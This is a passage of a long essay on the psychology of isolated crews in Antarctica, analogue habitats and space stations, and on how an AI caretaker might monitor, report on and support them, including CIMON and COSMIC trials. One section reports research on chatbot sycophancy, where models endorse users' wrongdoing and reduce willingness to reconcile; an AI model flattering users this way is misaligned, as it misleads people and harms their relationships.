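In two earlier Concordia winters, 2015 and 2016, crews wore wrist devices that logged one another by Bluetooth every minute (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026, *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*). The devices had an indoor range of 10 to 20 metres, so people counted as "together" might only have been in neighbouring rooms. In both winters, measured cohesion was lower in the second half than in the first because people spent more time alone. This again fits a gradual drawing apart.

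Time spent with others was a poor guide to who made a good crewmate. After each winter, the station's research doctor rated everyone on humour, tidiness, whether the doctor would want to winter with them again, and similar measures. The ratings rose with time spent among the crew in one year and fell with it in the other. One doctor's opinion each year is weak evidence, but it doesn't support an AI caretaker that assumes sociable people are healthy and treats being solitary as a problem.

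### Psychological hibernation

One Concordia study did find a dip followed by a recovery. Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018), in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, followed 27 people in two winter crews. Each month, the crews reported their mood, their sleep and how often they used four ways of coping: solving problems, distracting themselves or relaxing, avoiding difficulties, and telling themselves that things could be worse.

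All four kinds of coping declined in midwinter. The researchers had expected people to cope less actively, but to avoid difficulties more. Positive mood also sank towards midwinter and then recovered, while negative mood hardly changed and stayed low all year. People reported feeling less enthusiastic and interested, but not more afraid, guilty or irritable, and they seemed to be doing less of anything to cope with their situation. Sandal and colleagues call this psychological hibernation.

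The low point at Concordia fell in the third quarter of the stay, but those were also the coldest and darkest months. Separating the two effects would require a crew whose third quarter came in summer, such as one arriving in August, and nobody can reach the station between February and November. Without that comparison, darkness explains the dip at least as well as time into the stay does. Darkness also accounts for the recovery, since the sun returned before the crew went home.

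We don't yet know whether hibernation is good or bad for people. Sandal and colleagues lean towards good, because a person who can do nothing about the cold, the dark or the date of the next plane may be wise to save effort, and because most of the changes reversed later in the stay. They also note that people who are burning out detach themselves from their work in much the same way, and that a crew in this state might react slowly in an emergency. The flat scores for negative mood could mean that nobody was suffering, or that people didn't want to admit it.

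A caretaker that noticed someone becoming quieter and less enthusiastic in midwinter would face the same uncertainty, because trying to cheer them up might disturb a sensible way of getting through the winter. The slow reactions are a more practical worry, so the caretaker could reasonably check during those months whether the person still responds promptly to a fire drill, and leave them in peace if they do.

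### Wanting to be alone

People who live in close quarters need time alone. NASA considers privacy a top priority for a crew's psychological wellbeing, since a future crew may have to share a space about the size of a studio flat for years. Towards the end of the HI-SEAS missions, some crew members stayed up late and others got up early to have the habitat to themselves. Basner and colleagues cite older Antarctic research in which people wished to be alone to escape gossip and the constant lack of privacy, and most spent much of their leisure time by themselves. The same research found that too much isolation without support from others was harmful.

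A person who spends more time alone may be coping well or getting worse, and the two can look the same from outside. Rosenberg and colleagues recommend watching for later bedtimes or earlier mornings as a possible sign that people are avoiding conflict. That is sensible, but avoiding a conflict is sometimes the best way to handle it. In the 2015 Concordia crew, one person spent an average amount of time with the others for three months and then withdrew. Basner and colleagues argue that mission control could have noticed this and addressed it early, but they do not report whether the person was unhappy. An early conversation might have helped, or it might have annoyed someone who had found a way to live with the other twelve crew members.

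Other changes that occur at the same time should help the caretaker tell harmless solitude from worrying withdrawal. Someone who reads alone every evening but still comes to dinner, sleeps normally and keeps up with work they care about is probably fine. The same habit is more worrying if the person also stops sleeping normally, neglects favourite tasks and feels lonely despite choosing to be alone. None of these studies has tested such a rule. The caretaker's simplest option is to ask the person, and to believe a credible answer.

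The caretaker can also spoil solitude by starting a conversation whenever someone sits down alone. In a small habitat, it may be the only member of the household that can go completely quiet, and it should do so when asked.

### The missing sensor

In the later Concordia study, about 40% of the daily records from people's sensors showed no contact with anyone, compared with about 10% from sensors fixed to the walls. Some people had evidently taken theirs off, as the study allowed. The station doctor noticed that some did so deliberately, occasionally when they were also withdrawing from the others. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that taking off a sensor might itself be a sign of strain.

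Basner and colleagues left four of their 25 crew members out of the analysis because they had worn the device too little. Two of the four stopped wearing it altogether four months into the 2016 winter. If people who withdraw from the crew also tend to withdraw from the study, the published averages describe those who coped best with being watched.

A caretaker therefore shouldn't treat missing data as a sign that someone is well. An alarm that goes off only when a reading looks bad won't go off when a person stops providing readings. But the caretaker also shouldn't treat every removal of the sensor as a symptom. Batteries run down, and a watch gets in the way of manual work, so some of the Concordia crew wore theirs on an ankle or a belt. If taking off the sensor always brings a worried call from the doctor, people are no longer really free to take it off.

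The caretaker and the person could agree before the stay how the caretaker will respond to a gap. It might ask about the gap once, after three days, and accept "I wanted a break" as an answer. It would take the matter further only if there were other signs of trouble or the person didn't reply.

### A warning by the calendar or by the person

Suppose a crew of six will spend 400 days in isolation. One caretaker follows the third-quarter theory and watches everybody more closely from day 200 to day 300. Another compares each person's sleep, activity and social time with that person's own average for days 30 to 90, and issues a warning when a change has lasted two weeks.

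The second caretaker leaves the first month out of its baseline because people are not their usual selves then. Stress hormones at HI-SEAS were high at the start, and Hawkes and Norris found more negative mood at the beginning of Antarctic deployments than at the end. A baseline from those weeks would make a later decline look like a return to normal. The baseline must also stay fixed, because if the caretaker kept updating it, a person who withdrew and stayed withdrawn would soon count as normal again.

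The six crew members below are invented, but most resemble people in the studies. A is based on the person who withdrew in 2015, with unhappiness added. C declines late and does not recover, like the HI-SEAS crews. D has been low from the start, like the Mars-500 crew member with depressive symptoms. E is based on someone in the 2016 Concordia crew who spent an average amount of time with the others in every month except June, when the station takes a week off to celebrate midwinter.

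| | What happens | Calendar warning | Personal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Withdraws, unhappy, from day 120 | 80 days late | Day 134 |
| B | Low from day 220 to day 280 | In time | Day 234 |
| C | Gets worse from day 320 to the end | Missed | Day 334 |
| D | Low from the first week | 200 days late | Missed |
| E | Content, but mostly alone from day 170 to day 200 | False alarm | False alarm |
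| F | Well throughout | False alarm | None |

Four of the six people need help. Following the calendar, closer monitoring starts in time for one of them, starts late for two, and misses one. It also puts two healthy people under closer watch for 100 days. The personal warning identifies three of the four within two weeks but misses D, who would need the fixed thresholds that the Mars-500 results also call for. It wrongly flags only E.

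If all six crew members had slumped between days 200 and 300, following the calendar would have worked better, because it avoids the two-week delay in reacting. The common mood curve among the 423 Australians gives some reason to expect people's moods to change together. But the calendar only works if the slump comes when the theory predicts, and most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

Personal warnings also produce false alarms, which the six cases are too tidy to show. Between day 90 and day 400 there are 22 fortnights. If chance alone triggers a warning in one fortnight out of 20, each person will have about one false alarm during the stay, and the crew will have six or seven in total. A caretaker that treated each one as an emergency would exhaust everybody's patience by the spring. The first response should therefore be small and private, such as mentioning the change to the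 person and asking whether it bothers them.

The calendar is still useful for planning. An operator can save a new experiment or an unopened parcel for the second half of a stay, and the crew loses nothing if there is no slump.

### Telling people to expect a slump

Bechtel and Berning worried that people who know the length of their stay, and know that researchers expect a low after the midpoint, might report one because it is expected. Kanas and colleagues still list this among the possible reasons why some studies find the effect and others don't. These reports can be sincere, since someone who has read about the slump may watch for it, remember the bad days of the third quarter better than those of the second, and write them down in a journal.

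None of the studies above compared people who had heard about the slump with people who hadn't, so we don't know how much harm a forecast does. But Van Wijk thinks findings of this kind could help crews prepare realistically, and a person who feels low on day 230 may be relieved to hear that others felt the same and recovered.

Predicting a slump could help bring it about, but the more serious danger may be that the prediction hides another cause. If Byrd had expected to feel wretched in the second half of the polar night, he could have blamed the season for his headaches and exhaustion while his stove was poisoning him. A caretaker that believed in the slump could make the same mistake and reassure him that it would pass. When a person feels worse in the third quarter, the caretaker should look for a cause just as it would in the first, beginning with the air, the person's sleep and any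 bad news from home.

Before people leave, the caretaker could honestly tell them only that some find the second half harder, that many notice no difference, and that it can't predict which group they will be in. It should answer questions about the slump truthfully, but it has no reason to announce on day 200 that the difficult part is about to begin.

### Stays with no end date

The third quarter depends on the end date, so it moves when an operator changes that date. If a 300-day stay is extended to 400 days, the third quarter shifts from days 150–225 to days 200–300. A crew told of the extension on day 280 may already have cheered up at the thought of going home, and would now be back in the third quarter. That change of quarter doesn't help predict how they will take the news, though their disappointment is easy to foresee.

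An older person who can no longer leave the house has no homecoming to look forward to. Korotki at his weather station had no fixed date for going home either. Nobody can tell which quarter of such an isolation a person is in until it ends. If counting days causes the slump, these people should escape it, but they also miss the lift of seeing the end approach. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, since all the studies here followed people who expected to go home.

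A caretaker can still compare isolated people with their own past. Even that method needs adapting, because someone who lives alone has no crew to withdraw from, and a sensor that counts contacts would record very few even on a good day. The caretaker would have to look for other changes, such as a woman no longer ringing her sister on Sundays or opening her curtains. Smaller dates may matter to her as the end of a mission matters to a crew. If her son visits every other month, the week after he leaves may be harder than any that could be predicted from the calendar, and the caretaker can learn that only by knowing her.

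## Mir and the International Space Station: anger directed at the ground

Crew members in Hawaii and Antarctica sometimes dealt with tension by avoiding one another. That is harder for three people in orbit, who may also need one another's help at any moment. Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thinks this is why such crews displace their anger onto mission control. In a news release, UCSF's *Study* (2000), he says they may realize that a row with a crewmate could endanger the mission.

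A caretaker would need to recognise this displacement because the remedy depends on what is causing the anger. If a crew is angry with mission control because two of its members aren't speaking, a better schedule from the ground won't end the quarrel. But if the schedule really is impossible, treating the anger as a psychological symptom would insult the crew and leave the schedule unchanged.

### Weekly questionnaires in orbit

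*Psychosocial issues in space* (Kanas, Salnitskiy and colleagues, 2001) reports a study of the Shuttle/Mir programme, in which American astronauts lived with Russian crews on the space station Mir. Five astronauts, eight cosmonauts and 58 mission control staff filled in weekly questionnaires about their mood and the group they worked in. The team then repeated the study on the International Space Station with 17 crew members and 128 ground staff. *Human Interactions in Space* (Kanas, Ritsher and colleagues, 2005) reports that people answered four times before launch, every week in flight and twice afterwards. Crews completed 70% of the possible in-flight sessions on Mir and 83% on the International Space Station.

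The team looked for a pattern over time because asking people whether they are displacing their anger wouldn't work. A man who blames mission control for his mood will answer that mission control is to blame. If crew members turn their tension on the ground, they should feel less supported by the people outside in the weeks when they are tenser. Suppose a cosmonaut's tension score rises from 4 to 9 one week and falls back to 4 the next, while his rating of outside support drops from 7 to 3 and returns to 7. One such week means little, but if the two scores keep moving in opposite directions, they are negatively correlated, as the displacement hypothesis predicts.

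Kanas (2015), in *Psychology in deep space*, reports significant evidence of displacement on both stations and adds that a Beijing simulation using similar methods replicated the findings. In the Mir study, ground staff also directed tension at management. According to the UCSF release, they reported more tension, fatigue and confusion than the crews did, so a complaint from space may well have reached a controller who was under more strain than the sender.

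Several other things could produce the same correlation, which weakens the test. Poor support from the ground makes people tense. A failed cooling system could worry the crew and also keep controllers too busy to answer them. Or a tense person may rate everything lower. The questionnaires measured how supported people felt, but ruling out these explanations would also require a record of what the controllers did. If ratings of support fell in weeks when controllers answered as quickly as usual and granted as many requests, displacement would be much more plausible, especially if the tension had begun with a quarrel on board.

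Sandal (2001), in *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation*, followed three people through 135 days of confinement in a Mir simulator in Moscow. At first they competed over leadership. Around the middle the crew became less united and turned aggressive towards mission control, and in the final weeks they argued openly and shut one member out. The anger at the ground came while relations aboard were getting worse, which fits displacement. It also came before the open conflicts, so it may have delayed them. Or the three may just have been getting angrier with everybody.

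### When the ground is at fault

Crews often have good reason to complain. The Americans on Mir reported less support and more work pressure than the Russians, and Kanas's main explanation was that each was usually the only American in a crew of three, under a Russian commander, working in Russian. He cites a survey of 75 astronauts and cosmonauts and 106 mission control staff in which both groups named poor coordination between the space agencies as the biggest problem. Displaced anger among the crews can't easily explain why the ground staff agreed with them.

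The way controllers word their messages may also matter. For *Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?* (2018), Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues questioned the six members of an earlier HI-SEAS crew every week for eight weeks of a four-month mission. They define autonomy as a sense of acting willingly, which a person can have while following somebody else's advice. Crew members accepted instructions more readily, defied them less and cooperated better with the ground in weeks when they felt more autonomous. They also felt more autonomous in weeks when the ground seemed to offer choices and reasons instead of orders. This suggests that the ground's conduct is a cause, but the study has the same weakness as Kanas's: only the crew rated the messages, and somebody in a bad mood can read a suggestion as an order.

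### The Skylab 4 "strike"

The best-known quarrel between a crew and the ground took place on Skylab, the first American space station. Its last crew, Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue, spent 84 days in space starting in November 1973 and, according to many accounts, went on strike.

The journalist Henry Cooper started the story in 1976, when he wrote in The New Yorker that about halfway through the mission the men stopped work for a day and did what they felt like. A Harvard Business School case study added in 1980 that they had switched off the radio on 27 December and refused to talk to mission control. In 1997, The Christian Science Monitor's *Mir Woes Drive Effort To Help Crews Cope* described a "mutinous rejection of ground controllers", and in 2018 Goemaere and colleagues still wrote of a 24-hour shutdown.

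NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* gives the opposing account, based largely on transcripts that the agency released soon after the mission. The crew had a scheduled day off on 26 December, after a seven-hour spacewalk, and spent part of it observing the Sun and the Earth. On the 27th they carried out medical tests, seven and a half hours of solar observation and three television broadcasts. The station was out of radio range for a whole orbit on Christmas Day, and a tracking station in Madagascar failed to pick up its signal on the 28th. Either gap could have started the story of the silent radio. Gibson, the last surviving crew member, calls the stoppage a myth in BBC News' *Skylab*. The strike almost certainly didn't happen. NASA has an interest in denying a mutiny, but Cooper gave no source, the case study drew heavily on Cooper, and NASA found no mention of a strike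 in the press of the time.

The crew did have a serious dispute with mission control over their workload. American Spacecraft's *The Last Mission*, a copy of NASA's history of Skylab, describes how planners tried to push the new crew to match the pace of their exceptionally productive predecessors. The men were two hours behind after their first day in the workshop. About three weeks into the flight, Carr objected that on the ground, nobody would expect them to work 16-hour days for 85 days. Gibson called the mission "a 33-day fire drill". Because the press could listen to the live channel, they made many of these complaints to a tape recorder, and the transcripts took nearly a day to reach mission control.

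On 30 December the crew and the ground finally discussed the problem for 55 minutes, with a gap in radio contact. The crew wanted quiet time before bed, and Carr asked to fit in chores without a set time whenever they could. Morale rose, and NASA says productivity did too. If the anger had come from trouble among the three men, a looser timetable shouldn't have helped so much, so displacement is a poor explanation for this case. The conversation itself may have helped as much as any schedule change, since planners had already cut the workload by about 15% roughly two weeks earlier.

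### Delayed messages and crews that plan for themselves

On the way to Mars, even excellent controllers would sometimes give poor support because their answers would arrive late. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a mild test of this. Three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks, such as cleaning and spacesuit maintenance, and in four of them messages took 50 seconds each way. Crew wellbeing and communication quality were significantly worse with the delay, according to *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025). The experiment was small, and the astronauts thought some tasks needed too little conversation to be worth testing.

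Karasinski and colleagues found only 15 studies on the effects of delay that were relevant to spaceflight. In one simulation, one message in five reached its destination with a three-minute delay, compared with four in five without a delay. Members of simulated crews also described ignoring messages that were out of date when they arrived. These crews would have had reason to feel unsupported even without displacement. Frederiksen, in *Connecting With The Outside World*, treats kindness and wit in routine calls from the International Space Station as a form of support. Delay may weaken this support too, because a joke is hard to share when the response takes 40 minutes to arrive.

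But people who had lived with communication delays also told Karasinski and colleagues that they had fewer distractions, less micromanagement and closer bonds within the crew, although some had been severely lonely. Crews trained to write and track delayed messages rated their communication with the ground about as effective as on days without delay.

Kanas, Saylor and colleagues (2010), in *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments*, studied crews' freedom more directly, in undersea missions, an Arctic camp and a pilot study for Mars-500. They compared periods when crews planned much of their own work with periods when mission control planned it. Crews liked planning their own work, were generally in a better mood when they did, and still met their goals. Mission control staff were less sure what their job was during those periods. But in the Mars-500 pilot, the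 two Europeans reported a greater rise in low mood than the four Russians when the crew gained more control.

Kanas (2011), in *Increased Crewmember Autonomy during Long-duration Space Missions*, judges high autonomy safe and feasible, but he defines it to include delayed and infrequent contact. Crews got the freedom and the delay together, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the freedom. An AI caretaker risks taking over the control that the ground gave up. A crew freed from a rigid schedule written in Houston would gain little if software on board wrote an equally rigid one.

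### The caretaker as target or ally

None of these crews had an AI caretaker, so applying their experience to one is an inference. A system that hands out tasks, relays instructions and reminds people to exercise would be an obvious target for displaced anger. That might be useful up to a point, because swearing at software offends nobody. But people stop listening to something that infuriates them. If the same voice announces both exercise sessions and gas leaks, they may be slower to act on a leak. Keeping alarms separate from the companion, with a different sound and no conversation, would reduce that danger.

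The caretaker may also do harm by agreeing with the crew. Chatbots tend to flatter their users or agree with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

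In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. The first group felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, agreeable replies reduced willingness to make up by 21% in one and 28% in the other. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

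People placed more trust in the model that endorsed them, rated its answers more highly and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective. Making the tone neutral instead of warm, or telling people that the advice came from a machine, didn't significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to reconcile. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by adding a disclaimer or making the model less warm.

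These findings have limits when applied to crews. The participants were Americans living ordinary lives, the experiments measured what people intended after a single exchange, and newer models may behave differently. The comparison was also with a disapproving model, so disapproval may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. A caretaker that listens sympathetically and says nothing may therefore seem to be taking sides.

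The effect could be weaker in astronauts, who train for years with the people they would be complaining about. It could also be stronger, because a crew near Mars may discuss a quarrel only with one another and the caretaker, whereas a friend at home might soon hear both sides. A caretaker that talks to each crew member separately could do even more damage by agreeing with each one's complaints about the others. The results apply more directly to an older person living alone who tells a companion that her daughter never rings, because the participants described personal conflicts of that kind.

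### Handling a complaint

Suppose a flight engineer tells the caretaker on day 210 that mission control is useless and never reads what she sends. She had an argument with the commander that morning. The caretaker searches the message log and finds that she has asked five questions about a failing pump. The ground answered two within hours and has left three unanswered for more than two days.

The caretaker should tell her this. "Never" is wrong, but three unanswered questions about a pump are a real failure, and her argument with the commander doesn't excuse them. It should not tell her that she is displacing her anger. Kanas's correlations describe groups over many weeks and can't establish the cause of one remark, and she would reasonably feel dismissed. It could ask about the argument later, if she seems willing to talk about it. It should also avoid defending the ground for its own sake,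 because if it talked the crew out of their anger at Houston, they might become angry with one another.

Then it could offer to help her write home. In a useful message, she would list the three questions, say when she needs the answers and explain what she will do if none arrives. Kanas suggests ending delayed messages with possible replies for the recipient to choose from, which saves a round trip when the recipient would otherwise have to ask what she meant. She decides whether to send the message and how angry it should sound. The caretaker can advise her to cut an insult, but it shouldn't remove every sign of strain. Carr was slow to voice dissatisfaction, and the planners on the ground missed several of his complaints.

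Both sides will find this easier if they already know each other. *Lessons learned from Shuttle/Mir* (Kanas, Salnitskiy and colleagues, 2002) recommends team building that includes crews and mission control staff, and advises people in space and on the ground to watch for displacement. Carr's crew had spent little time with their flight controllers during training. If a caretaker will help write messages, the controllers should practise with it too, or they may dismiss a well-worded complaint as the software's work.

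### What the caretaker reports, and to whom

The Skylab crew also learned that equipment on board could reveal what they hid from the ground. On their first evening in space, Pogue vomited. Carr and Gibson feared that the doctors would overreact, so they talked about throwing the vomit bag out through the rubbish airlock and reported only that he felt nauseated. They had forgotten that a tape recorder was running. Staff in Houston routinely transcribed the tapes, and the next day the head of the astronaut office reprimanded the crew on the open channel.

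NASA had a good reason to want to know, because the previous crew had suffered badly from space sickness and NASA's doctors didn't fully understand it. But the reprimand probably made the crew less open about other things. Afterwards they carefully reported every mistake to the recorder, yet for weeks they were reluctant to admit publicly that they couldn't keep up. Mission control may have learned more about their errors but less about the strain that caused them. An AI caretaker with microphones in every room could have the same effect on a larger scale.

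Crews also hold things back when there is no recorder. Kanas describes Russian research in which space crews told ground personnel less over time and filtered what they did say, which the researchers called psychological closing. According to Goemaere and colleagues, the cosmonaut Valentin Lebedev and his crewmate once even chose not to report a fire on their station, because they didn't want to cause panic on the ground.

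The operator has to know about a fire, so the caretaker should report it whatever the crew prefers. For lesser matters, confidentiality can serve the operator's interests as well as the crew's. American Spacecraft's *The First Mission* recounts that during the first Skylab mission, NASA's public affairs office feared that private conversations with the crew would damage relations with the press, while the flight office believed that forbidding them could endanger the mission. Carr's long silence about the workload suggests that the flight office was right.

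The operator and crew could agree on rules like these before launch:

| What the caretaker learns | Who hears about it |
|---|---|
| A complaint about mission control | Nobody, unless the person sends it |
| Low mood or a quarrel, with no sign of danger | The person; the flight doctor if the person agrees |
| An illness or mistake that could affect the mission | The person has until an agreed deadline to report it; then the caretaker tells the doctor |
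| An immediate threat to somebody's life | The crew and the ground, at once |

Under these rules, Carr would have had until, say, the next morning to report the vomiting himself. He was already inclined to do so. Shortly before that evening's medical conference, he told Pogue, "I think we better tell the truth tonight".

The hardest cases would fall between the second and third rows. A man who is sleeping badly is in no danger, but he may be due to dock a spacecraft soon. The caretaker could tell the doctor, without giving the reason, that he shouldn't do the docking, though in a small crew the doctor could probably guess. Reporting only a crew average wouldn't hide much either. If ground staff receive a high weekly stress score for a crew of three and two of them are plainly cheerful on video, they know the third is the one under stress. Kintz and Palinkas withheld all details identifying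 the mission they studied, to keep three astronauts from being recognised.

A briefing before launch isn't enough, because people forget, as Carr and Gibson forgot about the recorder. A light that comes on whenever the caretaker is storing speech would help, and so would a reminder before somebody confides something that it would have to pass on. Goemaere and colleagues warn that crews may experience monitoring as controlling unless they willingly accept it, so the operator should also let them refuse any monitoring that safety doesn't require.

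At home, an older woman who complains to the companion about her daughter needs to know whether her daughter reads the transcripts.

### Bad news from home

In March 1978 the cosmonauts Yuri Romanenko and Georgy Grechko were near the end of a long stay on the Soviet station Salyut 6 when a visiting crew arrived. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article, one of the visitors told Romanenko that Grechko's father had died. Romanenko, the commander, had to decide when to tell Grechko, and he waited until they had landed.

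There were reasons to wait, since Grechko could do little about the death from orbit and still had to help shut down the station and get home safely. But the decision denied him any say in how his family mourned, and after the visitors left, Romanenko had to act normally in front of the only other person on board. One case can't establish how withholding news affects trust, but any later cosmonaut who heard the story had reason to wonder whether people who sounded cheerful on calls from home were hiding bad news.

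Skylab offers better evidence of how silence affects a crew during a mission. The controllers who spoke to Carr's crew never told them that their work was less than great, partly because the press was listening. Carr could tell that something was wrong, and by late December he was asking how far behind they were. Planners compared what his crew and the previous one had accomplished over the same two weeks of each mission and found no significant difference. A frank conversation could have eased his worry about a shortfall much sooner.

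If a caretaker lies to someone about their father, that person has reason to doubt its oxygen readings too. The caretaker should never lie to spare people's feelings, but it doesn't have to share all news immediately. Holding news for a few hours until a spacewalk ends is very different from holding it until landing. It is probably better for the person to hear the news in a relative's recorded voice than in the caretaker's, since people in simulations with delayed messages missed hearing voices and treasured the recordings they had.

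It is best to settle this before departure by asking each person which news they want to receive and when. Some may choose to hear nothing about a sick parent until they return. If they ask anyway, the caretaker needs to give the same reply whether or not the news is bad, so that the reply reveals nothing. It could say, "You asked me not to pass on news about your father's health. Do you want to change that?" If the person says yes, the caretaker should tell them everything it has held back and when the news arrived.

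## CIMON and COSMIC: AI companions tried with crews

Nobody has tested how an AI caretaker should handle a crew's complaints or bad news from home, because hardly any crew has had an AI caretaker. Sharp and colleagues found no eligible trial of an AI countermeasure up to April 2024. The closest was ANSIBLE, a virtual world in which HI-SEAS crews kept in touch with family and friends. Its designers planned an AI assistant to chat with the crew and monitor their wellbeing, but it is unclear from their later papers how anyone used it.

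AI companions are not unusual in having had little testing. According to *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration*, researchers have done little to test most psychological countermeasures used in spaceflight, including relaxation training and mindfulness.

### CIMON on the space station

CIMON, the Crew Interactive Mobile Companion, is a plastic sphere that weighs about 5 kg on Earth. Twelve fans let it float around a module, turn towards whoever is speaking, and nod or shake its "head". Airbus built it for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), IBM supplied the language software, and doctors at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich supervised the research on people.

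CIMON reached the International Space Station in July 2018. DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020) reports that it first worked with an astronaut that November, assisting Alexander Gerst for 90 minutes. CIMON could show and explain instructions for an experiment or a repair, leaving the astronaut's hands free. It could also film the work, but it could not learn by itself.

The conversation also depended on Earth. HSLU's *First rendez vous between CIMON and Alexander Gerst* (2018) describes how the signal went by satellite to a ground station in Lucerne and then to a data centre in Frankfurt. The satellite link took 0.4 seconds each way, which is tolerable in orbit. Near Mars, the same arrangement would delay every answer by at least six minutes, so a caretaker for a Mars crew has to run on onboard computers.

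The updated CIMON-2 followed in December 2019, with better microphones, a longer battery life and optional emotion analysis. Matthias Biniok, one of its developers, suggested in Axios' *Stopping a Mars mission from messing with the mind* (2019) that it could be a sounding board for astronauts who felt stressed but didn't want to tell their crewmates. Luca Parmitano tried the mood detection and played a few favourite songs on the first weekend of February 2020, according to ESA's *Luca meets space cyber assistant Cimon* (2020). It was his last weekend in space, so we can learn little from the session about how such a companion helps someone with months still to go.

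DLR's first analysis of CIMON-2 covered its flying, its response to spoken commands and its photography. The agency named stress reduction as a research goal but reported no measurements of stress or mood. Later, in July 2025, the Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi used CIMON to steer a camera robot in another module and find hidden objects, including a Rubik's Cube. IBM's *German, Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* (2025) lists communication between robots and public outreach as the aims of this game of hide-and-seek. *Off-World Mental Health* describes CIMON as help with work tasks, and emotional support as something its makers hoped to add.

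Any AI caretaker should copy CIMON-2's built-in switch, which let astronauts cut off the data from all its cameras and microphones, according to ASDNews' *CIMON is back on Earth after 14 months on the ISS* (2019). Carr and Gibson, who forgot that Skylab's tape recorder was running, would have welcomed such a switch.

For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists, several of whom had worked with CIMON. One engineer called the performance of earlier voice-controlled systems "consistently terrible". Many interviewees disliked the idea of software that imitates feelings. Another engineer thought it would feel wrong, at least at first, if an assistant detected a raised heart rate and began to speak more calmly.

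In *Deep space missions will test astronauts' mental health. Could AI companions help?*, the journalist Loeffler (2023) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that CIMON's biggest weakness was its lack of empathy. The interviews don't settle this, since none of the remarks about emotion that Bensch and colleagues quote came from an astronaut. Letting each person choose the tone seems safest. One interviewee said that some people would love a joke every five minutes, while others want military-style instructions and no small talk.

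### COSMIC at the LunAres station

Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, describe a system designed for companionship from the start. COSMIC combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, with an animated face whose expression changes with the tone of the conversation. The team, from the University of Kent and King's College London, deployed it at LunAres, a Polish station that hosts simulated missions.

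COSMIC's short-term memory keeps a single conversation coherent. Its long-term memory stores earlier mission events and things the person has confided, so that COSMIC can refer to them days later. If a woman mentions on day 3 that her father is having an operation the following week, COSMIC could bring it up on day 10. The team expects this shared history to build trust. COSMIC can also start a guided meditation or talk someone through a simulated spacewalk. It is not meant to replace professional care. Its designers programmed it not to probe, so the participants lead the conversation.

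The researchers planned to recruit up to 30 people, each of whom would talk to COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day over a 14-day mission. For comparison, they planned to use older data from the University of Central Florida on crews without an AI companion. So far they have published pilot results:

| | Before the mission | After | Fall | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Stress Scale | 18.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
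| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 40.4 | 36.6 | 3.8 | 0.77 |

The last column is not in the paper, but anyone can work it out from the published figures. It expresses each fall as a fraction of the normal spread of scores between people, which makes scales of different lengths comparable:

standardised change = (average before − average after) ÷ √((SD before² + SD after²) ÷ 2)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores differ. For loneliness, the standard deviations were 5.1 before and 4.8 after, and dividing the 3.8-point fall by their average, 4.95, gives 0.77. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so over two weeks with COSMIC, participants had a medium fall in stress and a nearly large fall in loneliness. They weren't especially lonely to begin with, since their average was below the 43 points that one study of older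 adults used as its threshold for high loneliness.

### How many people, and compared with whom?

Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues don't state how many people took part in the pilot, but about five probably rated how well 16 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "weird", described COSMIC. All 16 averages are multiples of 0.2, as they always would be if five people gave whole-number scores. Ten people would produce an odd tenth, such as 2.3, about half the time. The spread of the scores also fits. For "warm", the average was 2.20 and the standard deviation 0.45, exactly what results when four people answer 2 and one answers 3. No other group of up to 30 people could produce both figures. The estimate of five is still an inference, and a different number of people may have filled in the stress and loneliness questionnaires.

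If the number was five there too, their stress scores fell by seven points in total and their loneliness scores by 19. One person who had been nervous before the mission could account for the whole fall in stress. The average effect is also very uncertain. If people's scores before and after the mission were correlated at 0.7, which is plausible for a questionnaire repeated after two weeks, the 95% confidence interval for loneliness would run from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 8.6, and the interval for stress from a rise of about 1.6 to a fall of about 4.4.

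The pilot also had no similar crew going through the same mission at the same time without COSMIC, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. People may be tense before a mission and relieved when it ends. Five strangers who cook and clean together for a fortnight may also grow less lonely as they make friends. Either change would lower the scores even without an AI companion, and the pilot can't separate these effects from COSMIC's.

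Data from earlier crews are better than nothing, but those crews may have had different work, different crewmates and different reasons for volunteering. It would be more convincing to randomly assign COSMIC to some LunAres crews and ask the others to spend the same 20 minutes writing a diary. This would help show whether any benefit comes from COSMIC or simply from reflecting each day on how one feels.

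Such a trial would need many more people. If COSMIC lowered stress by 0.46 standard deviations more than a diary did, a simple comparison of scores at the end of the mission would need about 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.77 in loneliness, about 27 per group would be enough. The actual numbers would have to be higher, because crewmates' scores are not independent of one another.

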